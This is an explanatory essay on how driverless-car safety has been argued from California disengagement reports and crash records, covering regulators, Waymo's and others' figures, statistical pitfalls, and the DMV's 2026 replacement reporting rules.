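# Disengagement reports and crash records as evidence that autonomous vehicles can be trusted

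## How driverless cars are tested, permitted and monitored

Driverless cars, or autonomous vehicles, can drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, at least in some places and conditions. In the United States they work mainly as taxis. The largest operator, Waymo, started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 American cities with Waymo service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

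A company that wants to put driverless cars on public roads, or expand their use, has to persuade regulators and the public that they are safe. Much of the argument has been that the cars have already driven a long way with few failures or crashes, so it is reasonable to let them drive more. For years California made companies report how often their test cars had to drop out of autonomous mode, and these reports have been one of the two main sources of evidence. The other is companies' published comparisons between their own crash rates and those of human drivers. How much either kind of number can prove depends on details such as who was driving.

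### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, in all conditions), in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and stay ready to take over. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both available in cars sold to the public, are Level 2 systems. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision, as Waymo's taxis do. A Level 3 car lets the person stop watching the road, but they must stay in the driver's seat because the car may prompt them to take over. IIHS calls Level 3 cars very rare, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

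A crash record shows more about the software's driving at Level 4 than at Level 2. A thousand miles without a crash at Level 2 depends on both the software and the person supervising it. The mileage total is the same whether the software drove well or drifted toward a barrier three times and the person corrected it each time. The pair can also do worse than either part would suggest, because supervising is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. A Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat has no driver to correct it, so its crash record reflects the software's own driving much more closely.

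The standard term for the system that drives the car at Levels 3 to 5 is an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE, quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018), defines it as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within limits. California law draws the line in nearly the same place. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft ruling by a state utilities commissioner, cites the state's regulation, which defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Because Level 2 cars need a person to monitor them, they fall outside California's permit system and so outside most of the evidence that follows.

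### Where the car may drive, and who is aboard

An ADS's operational design domain is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions in which its developer designed it to work. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighborhood in good weather. Real domains can be very narrow. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued the state's first permit for paid driverless rides to Cruise, then a General Motors company. The permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It did not allow them to operate in heavy rain, heavy fog or heavy smoke, or in any hail, sleet or snow. A good record under those terms is evidence about slow night driving in decent weather. It may also be evidence about driving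 in a rainy rush hour, but that would need a separate argument.

During testing, most companies put a safety driver in the car to watch the ADS and take over when needed. As with Level 2 systems, this makes the crash record hard to interpret, because a good safety driver prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused. A clean record may reflect the driver's alertness as much as the software's ability. An obvious response is to count takeovers instead of crashes, which is the idea behind California's disengagement reports.

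Waymo uses the term "rider-only miles" for all miles driven without a human driver in the vehicle. Despite the name, these include miles a car covers empty on its way to a pickup or a charging depot. The empty share can be large. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

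Cars without a human driver can still get human help. When a car meets a situation it cannot interpret, it can contact a remote assistant, who supplies information or advice while the automated driving system continues to drive. Waymo says this arrangement has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason the company could grow safely. A rider-only record therefore reflects the performance of the car and its remote assistants together. That seems a fair thing to measure, since the public encounters the same system on the road, but a change in staffing could alter the record without any change to the car.

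### Three agencies

California has been the center of American testing, and its rules have shaped much of the evidence. A 2012 state law opened public roads to test cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. It wrote the rules for the first in 2014 and for the other two in 2018. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies held a permit to test with a safety driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58, and only six had ever received a permit to test without one. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

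Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The permit limits the company to a stated operational design domain. To add territory, the company must apply again and wait for approval. Most of the argument over driving records has therefore been about whether to extend permission to another city, the freeway or a new vehicle.

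The CPUC regulates companies that carry passengers for money. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes four programs, which differ in whether a safety driver is aboard and whether the company may charge. Under the two pilot programs, companies carry passengers in test cars for free. Under the two deployment programs, they may collect fares, but they first need the DMV's deployment permit. According to an undated list, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, Waymo holds the only active permit for paid driverless rides, Zoox, another robotaxi company, may carry passengers without a driver but may not charge them, and Cruise's permits are suspended.

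CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes a recent expansion that went through both agencies. In November 2025 the DMV approved a new vehicle for Waymo and a larger territory in northern and southern California. Waymo then asked the CPUC to accept an updated passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as harassment, accessibility and how riders reach support staff. San Diego's transit agency objected, partly because stalled Waymos might block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff answered that whether the cars could operate safely on public roads was a question for the DMV, and approved the plan in August 2026. In California, then, the DMV judges driving safety, even though the CPUC gives the final approval before paid rides begin.

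The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, looks for defects in vehicles already on the road and oversees recalls, but it issues none of these permits. A recall of a driverless car may require only a software update. In 2023, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and that other vehicles had rear-ended them. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had issued a software recall. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes that involve automated driving.

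### Three records

California's disengagement and crash reports are the oldest records companies have used to argue that their autonomous vehicles can be trusted. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode during testing because the technology had failed or safety required a person to take over. Companies with testing permits filed a yearly summary of their autonomous miles, their disengagements and the causes. They did not have to file for cars operating under deployment permits, so the disengagement reports never covered the paid driverless service that people now argue about. The DMV stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026 and now asks for other data.

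Companies report crashes to California and to federal regulators. Since 2014, California has required companies testing on its roads to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount. The federal reports, required under NHTSA's Standing General Order, cover the whole country. IIHS notes that NHTSA set up the federal database mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. The reporting rules reflect that purpose, since companies must report their crashes but not how many miles they drove or whether a human was at the wheel for those miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not.

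The remaining record is what companies publish about themselves, and Waymo's is by far the most developed. On its online safety hub, Waymo compares its crash rate with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human-driven vehicles crash under similar conditions. It calculates its rate from the crashes it has reported to NHTSA and its own mileage. The unit is incidents per million miles, meaning the number of vehicles involved in a given kind of crash for every million miles driven. Waymo offers the underlying data for download, and its researchers have published the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

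All three records begin with a company's own staff deciding what to log, and the company has the most to gain from a good record, though NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, and a crash that deploys an airbag or brings an ambulance is hard to hide.

### From a record to a permission

The argument from any of these records to wider permission has the same shape, and it takes four steps:

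1. The company counted the events correctly.
2. The count, divided by the right amount of driving, gives a meaningful rate.
3. That rate is better than a fair comparison.
4. The past rate predicts how the cars will drive under the wider permission.

Each step depends on the one before, but each can also fail on its own. Even a perfect count is no use if it is compared with an unfair benchmark, and results from a fair comparison on city streets do not show how safe the cars are on freeways.

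Waymo's breakdown by type of crash adds up to 79 crashes through June 2026 in which an airbag went off in any of the vehicles. That count is probably close to right, because few events in road safety are as clear as an airbag going off. Disengagements are much less clear, because the company had to judge whether a safety driver took over because safety required it or just out of caution.

A crash count means very little without the amount of driving it covers, which is called exposure. For example, 79 crashes over 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.29 per million miles. The California State Assembly reports that companies notified NHTSA of 927 crashes in twelve months, but nobody can say whether that is a lot or a little, because most of the companies involved do not publish their miles. The crashes and the miles also have to come from the same driving. IIHS researchers reviewed federal reports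 from 2021 to 2024 and found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would normally have called the police, but only 64 of them had happened in driverless operation. Dividing all 89 by Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles would have made its crash rate look 39% higher than it was.

Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is 82% lower than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, which is 1.61 per million miles. The benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. That average is the right comparison for judging whether streets get safer when a Waymo replaces a typical car, but anyone who thinks a machine should match a sober, attentive driver will want a stricter benchmark. Disengagement rates had a worse problem because human drivers have no equivalent event, so people could only compare one company with another or with its own earlier years.

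The argument is most open to challenge when it uses past crashes to predict future safety. Waymo's 271.3 million miles all come from five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), with almost two thirds from Phoenix and the Bay Area, but the company now operates in 15 cities. The total also combines miles driven over several years with different software releases. Waymo describes the figures as "retrospective validation" and says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In public debate, people tend to give the crash figures more weight than Waymo does.

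Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in every other market. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so it is not evidence for or against the DMV's decision.

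## How a disengagement report was made and what the reports showed

In March 2016, a Waymo test car on a California street detected what the company calls a "software discrepancy" and signaled its safety driver to take over. The driver had control 1.7 seconds later. Waymo's (2016) annual report to the DMV describes the event in one line, giving the month, the kind of road, the reaction time and the phrase "Disengage for a software discrepancy". The report gives a total of 124 such events for the year. An outsider cannot tell from the one-line entry what the car was doing or what would have happened if the driver had reacted more slowly.

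### From the road to the filing

The automated driving system initiated some disengagements. Waymo's cars ran thousands of self-checks every second and handed control to the safety driver if, for example, the main driving system lost contact with its backup, a position sensor gave strange readings, or something seemed wrong with the steering or brakes. Google told Fortune (2016) that the car alerted the driver with a red light and a "ding ding". Waymo's drivers took an average of 0.9 seconds to respond in 2016. Safety drivers also initiated disengagements themselves. Waymo told them to take control whenever they had any doubt about safety, and they sometimes took over to make the ride more comfortable or keep traffic flowing.

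Companies never reported most of these takeovers to the DMV. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but the company reported 124 cases for 2016. The legal definition allowed it to leave out the rest. Section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted a switch out of autonomous mode only if the car had detected a "failure of the autonomous technology" or if safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control". For test cars with nobody at the wheel, a switch counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. The DMV chose this wording so that companies would not report every "common or routine disengagement".

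Deciding whether safety "requires" a takeover often involves guesswork, because a driver who brakes for a cyclist cannot know whether the car was about to brake too. Waymo judged these cases with a simulator that replayed each takeover without the driver's intervention and predicted what the car and everyone nearby would have done. The simulator could also run thousands of variations with slightly different speeds and angles. The rule did not require simulation, so another company could have relied on its drivers' opinions.

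Companies had to file their reports by January 1 for the twelve months that ended on November 30. California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the form companies used in later years, has a row for each event. The company gave the date, the vehicle's identification number, the type of road and who started the disengagement (the driving system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also described the cause in language that a non-technical reader was supposed to understand. A second table listed each vehicle's autonomous miles by month. The DMV published the filings early in the new year, and a company that did not file could lose its permit.

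The reports excluded deployed cars and Level 2 systems. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) also lists testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation among the exclusions. In 2018 Waymo drove about six million miles on public roads across the country, 1.2 million of them in California, so its report for that year covered about a fifth of its road testing. Tesla reported no testing for 2020 because its "Full Self-Driving" system counted as Level 2. In later years, the exclusion of deployed cars had the largest effect. Waymo's report for 2025 covers 3.3 million test miles, a small fraction of its driving in California.

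These exclusions also make the state's yearly totals hard to interpret. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) put the total for 2023 at 9,068,861 miles. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) put the total for 2024 at 4,498,066, and in 2025 the total rose above nine million again. Test mileage falls when companies test less or when a company moves its cars from a testing permit to a deployment permit, and the totals do not separate the two.

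### The figures from 2015 to 2025

Waymo has the longest record of any large tester. The company's filings and blog posts give its mileage and disengagement rates up to 2018, and Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain* gives the number of disengagements for 2018. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from a table of all companies in Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally of the DMV data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The counts for 2017 and 2019 are calculated from the published miles and rates.

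| Waymo's report for | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | about 1.26 million | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | more than 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

Waymo's disengagement rate fell most between 2015 and 2016, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. Nearly all of the drop was in failures that set off the cars' own alarms, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while takeovers by the driver for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Fewer alarms could mean that the hardware and software had become more robust, or that engineers had made the alarms less sensitive. Waymo wrote that it set the alarm thresholds conservatively but did not publish them.

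From 2017 to 2018, the distance between Waymo's disengagements almost doubled while its mileage more than tripled. Waymo (2019) cited this as a sign that its cars were "getting better at recognizing and handling a wide variety of driving situations". By the same logic, its cars would have been worse at driving in 2025 than in 2020, because the distance between disengagements was about a third shorter. Waymo opened driverless taxi services in San Francisco and Los Angeles between those years. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements.

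Consumer Watchdog's 2025 tally also covers two smaller companies. Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, or one every 60,682 miles. Nuro, which makes the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi, reported 244 in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. The tally's mileage for all three companies adds up to 4.7 million, about half of the DMV's total for the year. The tally may leave out tests without a safety driver, which the DMV has published in a separate file.

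A rate based on 20 events is quite imprecise. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for 20 of them in 1.2 million miles is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. For Waymo's 174 events the interval is roughly 16,600 to 22,400 miles, and for Nuro's 244 it is 570 to 735. The differences between the three companies are therefore too large to be due to chance, but they could still come from different roads or different judgments about when safety requires a takeover.

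Zoox's improvement was also far larger than chance could produce. Claims Journal (2018) reported 14 disengagements in 2,244 miles for 2017, or one every 160 miles. By Crowe's figures, Zoox had one every 1,627 miles in 2020. Other companies' figures fluctuated in ways that are harder to attribute to the software. Apple went from 1.1 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, a hundredfold gain.

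### What researchers made of the data

The reports were valuable to academics because companies normally keep reliability data secret. The DMV archives reports more than two years old and sends them out on request, so *04 CA DMV Mileage and Disengagement Reports* (Tan, 2022) collected the originals in one place for other researchers.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful statistical treatment of the reports. It covers two years, from December 2017 to November 2019, and the four companies that had tested most: Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. Together these companies had 482 cars and 479 disengagements. The study starts in December 2017 because earlier reports gave only monthly counts, while later ones dated each event.

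Their model treats disengagements as events that recur at a changing rate. For car *i* on day *t*, the expected rate is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which all of a company's cars share. The model therefore does not mistake a busy month for a bad one. What the researchers wanted to know was how λ₀ changed over the two years. They estimated it with standard curves from software engineering, where failures usually become rarer as engineers find and fix faults, and then with a more flexible curve to check whether the standard ones fit.

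The rate fell for three of the companies. Waymo started near 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles and Cruise near 0.2, and both ended around 0.05, or one every 20,000 miles. Pony.ai's rate fell from about 10 to 0.1, but all its early events came from two cars that had driven very little, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Zoox's rate stayed constant at about 0.6 (95% range 0.46 to 0.77). Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others, and found hardly any evidence that they were. One would expect this if most disengagements come from software that all the cars in a fleet share.

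Hong and colleagues interpret a falling disengagement rate as better reliability, but the data cannot fully support this because the reports do not give the car's speed or the type of road it drove on. A company could lower its rate by moving its tests to quieter streets, and the model would show the same downward curve.

Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to software discrepancies, 30 to unwanted maneuvers by the car, 20 to perception errors and only ten to reckless behavior by other road users. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) looked for causes across the whole industry. They trained a language model to extract the cause from each written description, using 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020. They first discarded descriptions of fewer than five words and everything from Apple and Uber, which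 had both repeated the same text many times. Test drivers had started more than 80% of the disengagements, and more than 75% were caused by problems in the driving system, such as a failure to perceive something or a badly planned path. In about a fifth of the driver-initiated cases, the cause was something about the test driver, such as discomfort with how the car was driving.

These percentages mostly reflect the companies whose cars disengaged most. According to Crowe's figures for 2020, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota reported almost two thirds of all disengagements in California while driving less than 2% of the miles. Waymo and Cruise drove about 70% of the miles and reported 48 of the roughly 3,700 disengagements. A study that pools every report therefore provides little evidence about the cars closest to carrying passengers without a driver.

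The descriptions also give little detail. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found 6,584 disengagements in the reports for 2023 but only 312 different descriptions, because each company tended to reuse stock phrases. Ward grouped the descriptions by vocabulary. More than half of the events fell into one group, and Ward attributed 1,926 of those to wrong predictions that led to a poor plan of movement. With so few distinct phrases, a category that size could reflect the wording habits of one or two companies. Ward also mentions an attempt to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios, in which many descriptions turned out to hold too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

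Studies that connect disengagements to crashes would be the most useful for judging whether autonomous vehicles can be trusted, but the early reports allowed only rough comparisons. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, studied reports from 2014 to 2017 and found one accident for every 178 disengagements, as Ward recounts. A safety driver had usually stepped in, so the ratio reflects how well cars and drivers did together and should not be read as the chance that a given disengagement will end in a crash. A regulator would want to know how many of the other 177 would have ended badly with nobody in the car, which cannot be worked out from the ratio.

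Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Banerjee and others that examined 5,328 disengagement reports alongside 42 crash reports. It estimated that the test cars had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. The wide range shows how little researchers can conclude from 42 crashes once they divide them among companies. The study probably also overstates the difference, because the test cars' count includes the kind of minor scrapes that ordinary drivers often don't report.

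### How the reports became a ranking

Claims Journal (2020) called the reports "the only standardized measure of this technology" that the American public could see. Reporters and enthusiasts divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies and see who was ahead. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton credited "hard-working redditors" with adding up some of the figures. He called disengagements "a messy statistic" but concluded from the totals that only Waymo and Cruise showed signs of real capability.

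Much of the coverage also ranked companies while warning against comparing them. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) warned that it was "dangerous to draw comparisons" and then named Waymo "by far the leader". Insurance Journal reported Waymo's lead in its headline, *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo's Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018). Automotive Fleet wrote that Apple had "fared worst of all AV developers", and Crowe called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse". The California DMV has objected to such comparisons since at least the reports for 2018, which it said were "not intended to compare one company with another". It repeated the point in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

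A few disengagements could have changed the order of the 2020 ranking. Waymo came first with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520, but two more disengagements in the whole year would have put Waymo behind Cruise. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third with 20,367 miles per disengagement, based on only two disengagements. The 95% confidence interval for a count that small runs from about 5,600 to 168,000 miles per disengagement, so AutoX could have belonged well above Waymo or close to Nuro, which came eighth.

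Companies quoted the figures when it suited them. Waymo (2017) offered its report for 2016 as an "indication" of progress, although Waymo told the DMV in that report that minimizing disengagements was not the aim of testing. Waymo (2018) pointed to "continued improvement year-over-year". In a blog post that Crowe quotes, Cruise advertised its average for 2020 and said it had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of the year. By then Waymo had changed its position. In the year it topped the table, it wrote on Twitter that the numbers had "limited value" for judging its technology or telling companies apart, and that a year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

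The companies' critics also used the table. Consumer Watchdog published its tally for 2025 as part of a campaign against an Uber ballot measure that, the group says, would limit Uber's liability, including for its driverless cars. The group compared Nuro's 646 miles with Waymo's 19,234 and Zoox's 60,682, and argued that Nuro's technology was unproven and that deploying it would make Californians "guinea pigs".

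## Why disengagement rates did not measure safety, and what California replaced them with

Consumer Watchdog's comparison does not show that Nuro had the weakest driving system, because California's rules did not require the three companies to test on the same streets, use equally cautious safety drivers, or count takeovers in the same way. The disengagement rate depended on all of these as well as on the quality of the software, and outsiders could not separate their effects.

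### What else moved the rate

The most basic problem was that each company decided which takeovers to report. In 2016 Waymo reported 124 out of many thousands. If the total was, say, 5,000, and Waymo's reviewers had counted one more in every hundred, the company would have reported 174. Its score would have dropped from 5,128 miles per disengagement to about 3,650 with the same driving. Waymo at least had a simulator to help with these decisions, but if a simulator replays a scene as the car perceived it, a pedestrian the car never detected will be missing from the replay too.

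A company could also raise its score by testing on easier roads. For example, a car might need a takeover every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 5,000 miles downtown. If it split its miles evenly, it would average one takeover about every 9,100 miles. If it drove 80% of its miles on freeways, the average would rise to about 17,900 miles, although the car would be no better. Because the reports did not divide miles by type of road, outsiders could not calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets. The score also discouraged companies from testing where the car struggles, which is where engineers learn most.

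The safety driver's temperament also affects the disengagement rate. A driver who sees a truck edging out of a side street has about a second to decide whether the car has detected it. A cautious driver takes over at the first sign of trouble, often when the car would have handled the situation safely. Reviewers cannot exclude all of these cases afterward, so a fleet with cautious drivers will probably report more disengagements. This is perverse, because cautious drivers make testing safer for everyone on the road.

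Test drivers also intervene less as they gain experience. After six months in a car that handles side streets well, a driver will let it get closer to a truck before taking over, so disengagements become rarer even if the software hasn't changed. Some of this is reasonable, because the driver has learned what the car can do. But disengagements also become rarer when drivers get bored or complacent, as people who supervise Level 2 systems often do, and the company's disengagement rate then improves even though its testing has become more dangerous.

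Publishing the figures probably made this worse. Once reporters ranked companies by them, a company benefited whenever its drivers did not take over or its reviewers did not count a takeover. It could improve its ranking with better software, but telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over would be quicker and cheaper. This incentive does not prove that any company acted on it, and one serious crash would harm a company far more than a lower ranking. It would still be better if safety drivers had no reason to hesitate.

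### How the safer fleet can have the worse score

Suppose two companies, A and B, each test for a million miles on the same streets. A's software makes 20 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and B's makes 50. A's cautious safety drivers catch 19 of the 20 mistakes, but they also take over 181 times when the car would have been fine. A's reviewers cannot tell the necessary takeovers from the unnecessary ones, so they report all 200. B's more relaxed drivers catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and take over unnecessarily only ten times.

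| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mistakes that would cause a crash | 20 | 50 |
| Mistakes that the safety drivers catch | 19 | 40 |
| Unnecessary takeovers in the report | 181 | 10 |
| Reported disengagements | 200 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Crashes during testing | 1 | 10 |

B's score is four times better than A's, even though B's software makes dangerous mistakes two and a half times as often and B had ten crashes during testing to A's one.

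The number of disengagements that a company reports, D, is

D = pH + U

where H is the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes, p is the share of them that safety drivers catch, and U is the number of unnecessary takeovers that end up in the report. A regulator deciding whether to let a company remove the safety driver wants to know H, because with an empty driver's seat nobody will catch the mistakes. The reports gave only D.

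Better reviewing would shrink U, but it would not solve the problem. If B's drivers had caught only 18 of the 50 mistakes, and both companies had reported only the necessary takeovers, B would have reported 18 disengagements to A's 19, but B would also have had 32 crashes. A low disengagement rate is therefore little evidence of safety unless the company's crash record over the same miles is also good.

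### The case for the reports

The reports did have advantages. Every company with a testing permit had to file them, and anyone could read them. Voluntary safety figures are less representative, because companies with good figures are more likely to publish them. Disengagements are also much more common than crashes, so a change in their rate can show up years before a change in the crash rate could.

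A trend within one company is more informative than a comparison between two, because the company's counting rules and driver training may stay roughly the same from year to year. Better software probably contributed to the declines that Hong and colleagues found at Waymo and Cruise. But attributing a decline to software assumes that nothing else changed, and readers could not check that from the public reports.

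The DMV was still defending the reports in April 2025. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) called them "a data point that can inform the department of potential challenges" and said that the department used them to discuss problems and fixes with companies. This seems to be their best use. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can only compare the numbers in the table, a regulator can ask the company what caused a strange one.

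### Why California dropped them

In April 2025, the DMV proposed expanding disengagement reporting. Companies would have had to report every month and include any takeover the safety driver thought appropriate, even if a simulation later suggested it had been unnecessary. The only exceptions were disengagements the company expected, either as part of a planned test or because the car had reached the edge of its permitted area. The draft wording, in California DMV's *Express Terms*, would also have required the software version and a cause from a standard list, such as a perception or prediction error.

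These changes would have taken most of the judgment away from companies and let researchers connect shifts in the rate to particular software releases. They would also have counted every cautious takeover, so U in the formula would have been much larger, and a company with careful safety drivers would have looked even worse than before.

The DMV later described the industry as "collectively opposed" to the expansion. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine reasons and that reporting every case would be a burden. They wanted to report failures of the driving system "in lieu of disengagements", according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (December 2025). By then the DMV had agreed, and its revised draft dropped disengagement reports. Consumer advocates and local transportation agencies had also attended the public hearing in June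 2025, but the DMV's explanation for the repeal relies on the industry's comments. The DMV announced the final rules, which were approved on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency removed disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also says the old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule was actually narrower, covering only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety.

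The DMV's description fits its 2025 proposal much better than the rule that was in force. It may also reflect what some companies filed, since Zhang and colleagues found reports of takeovers caused by the driver's discomfort. But the surplus of harmless events was only part of the problem. The reports also left out every dangerous mistake that the safety driver missed, and companies could decide which takeovers had been necessary. The new reports do not fully solve either problem.

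### What companies report now

Most of the new reporting requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on approval. The new figures cover only a few months, and they can't continue the old series because companies now count different events. According to the California State Assembly, all the new operating reports except the one on hard braking apply to deployed cars as well as test cars, so the new figures cover more cars.

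The closest successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the testing rules, defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from driving reliably, including one that leaves its performance "degraded or inhibited". In tests with a safety driver, the company must report each time the driver took over in response to such a failure. The report must include the time, location and cause, and the company may not leave out a case because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome.

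The ban on using simulations closes one large gap in the old rule, but the word "malfunction" may open another. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are all working, but it misjudges a cyclist's speed and starts to pull out, and the safety driver brakes. One company might call the misjudgment a malfunction, while another might say the system worked as intended but made a poor decision. Under the old rule, both companies should have reported the event, because safety required a takeover. It is unclear how many of the unwanted maneuvers and perception errors in Waymo's report for 2016 would count today.

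The new count still depends on the safety driver noticing a problem, and it leaves out the software version, which the DMV had planned to collect for each event. The count is probably not useful for comparing two companies.

For cars with nobody at the wheel, companies report immobilizations. These are stops in an active traffic lane after which the car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. Each report includes how long the car was stopped before a person drove it, what the company tried first, whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 meters. Until now, according to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew about such stops only from social media and news reports.

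A stalled car is visible to bus drivers, police and anyone stuck behind it, so a company would struggle to hide many immobilizations. The definition of an immobilization is more of a concern. In 2025 the California DMV noted that remote assistants resolve many of these stops and chose to count only those they cannot resolve. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice apparently does not count, while one that a technician drives away after five minutes does. A company could lower its total by leaving cars in place while its assistants keep trying to get them moving. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and the new definition would exclude any of those stops that ended without a human driving the car. The reporting form is somewhat confusing because it lists a remote assistant's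 command as one way the car left the lane.

The hard-braking reports have the most precise definition. A test car's braking counts if all of the following are true:

- The automated driving system slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, or about 6.7 miles per hour.
- The deceleration exceeds 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g), for at least half a second.
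- The speed limit is 35 miles per hour or higher.

The DMV based its original threshold of 0.5 g on research about human drivers, whose hard braking often means that they reacted late. One analysis it cited, by Mao and others in 2021, found that 0.47 g was the best threshold for identifying problem drivers. Hard braking by an automated driving system is harder to interpret, because the car may have reacted promptly to a child in the road or detected something that was not there. Braking for nothing is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time, and 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to research quoted by the California State Assembly. The braking report therefore includes the type of object the system detected, with "no recognized object" as one option, as well as the distance to it and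 the closing speed. A cluster of hard stops for no recognized object would be one of the more useful findings the new data could provide.

The original proposal covered all public roads. The California DMV limited it to faster roads after companies objected, arguing that too many "benign safety maneuvers" might mislead the public and that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision at higher speeds. This leaves out many of the residential and downtown streets where robotaxis work.

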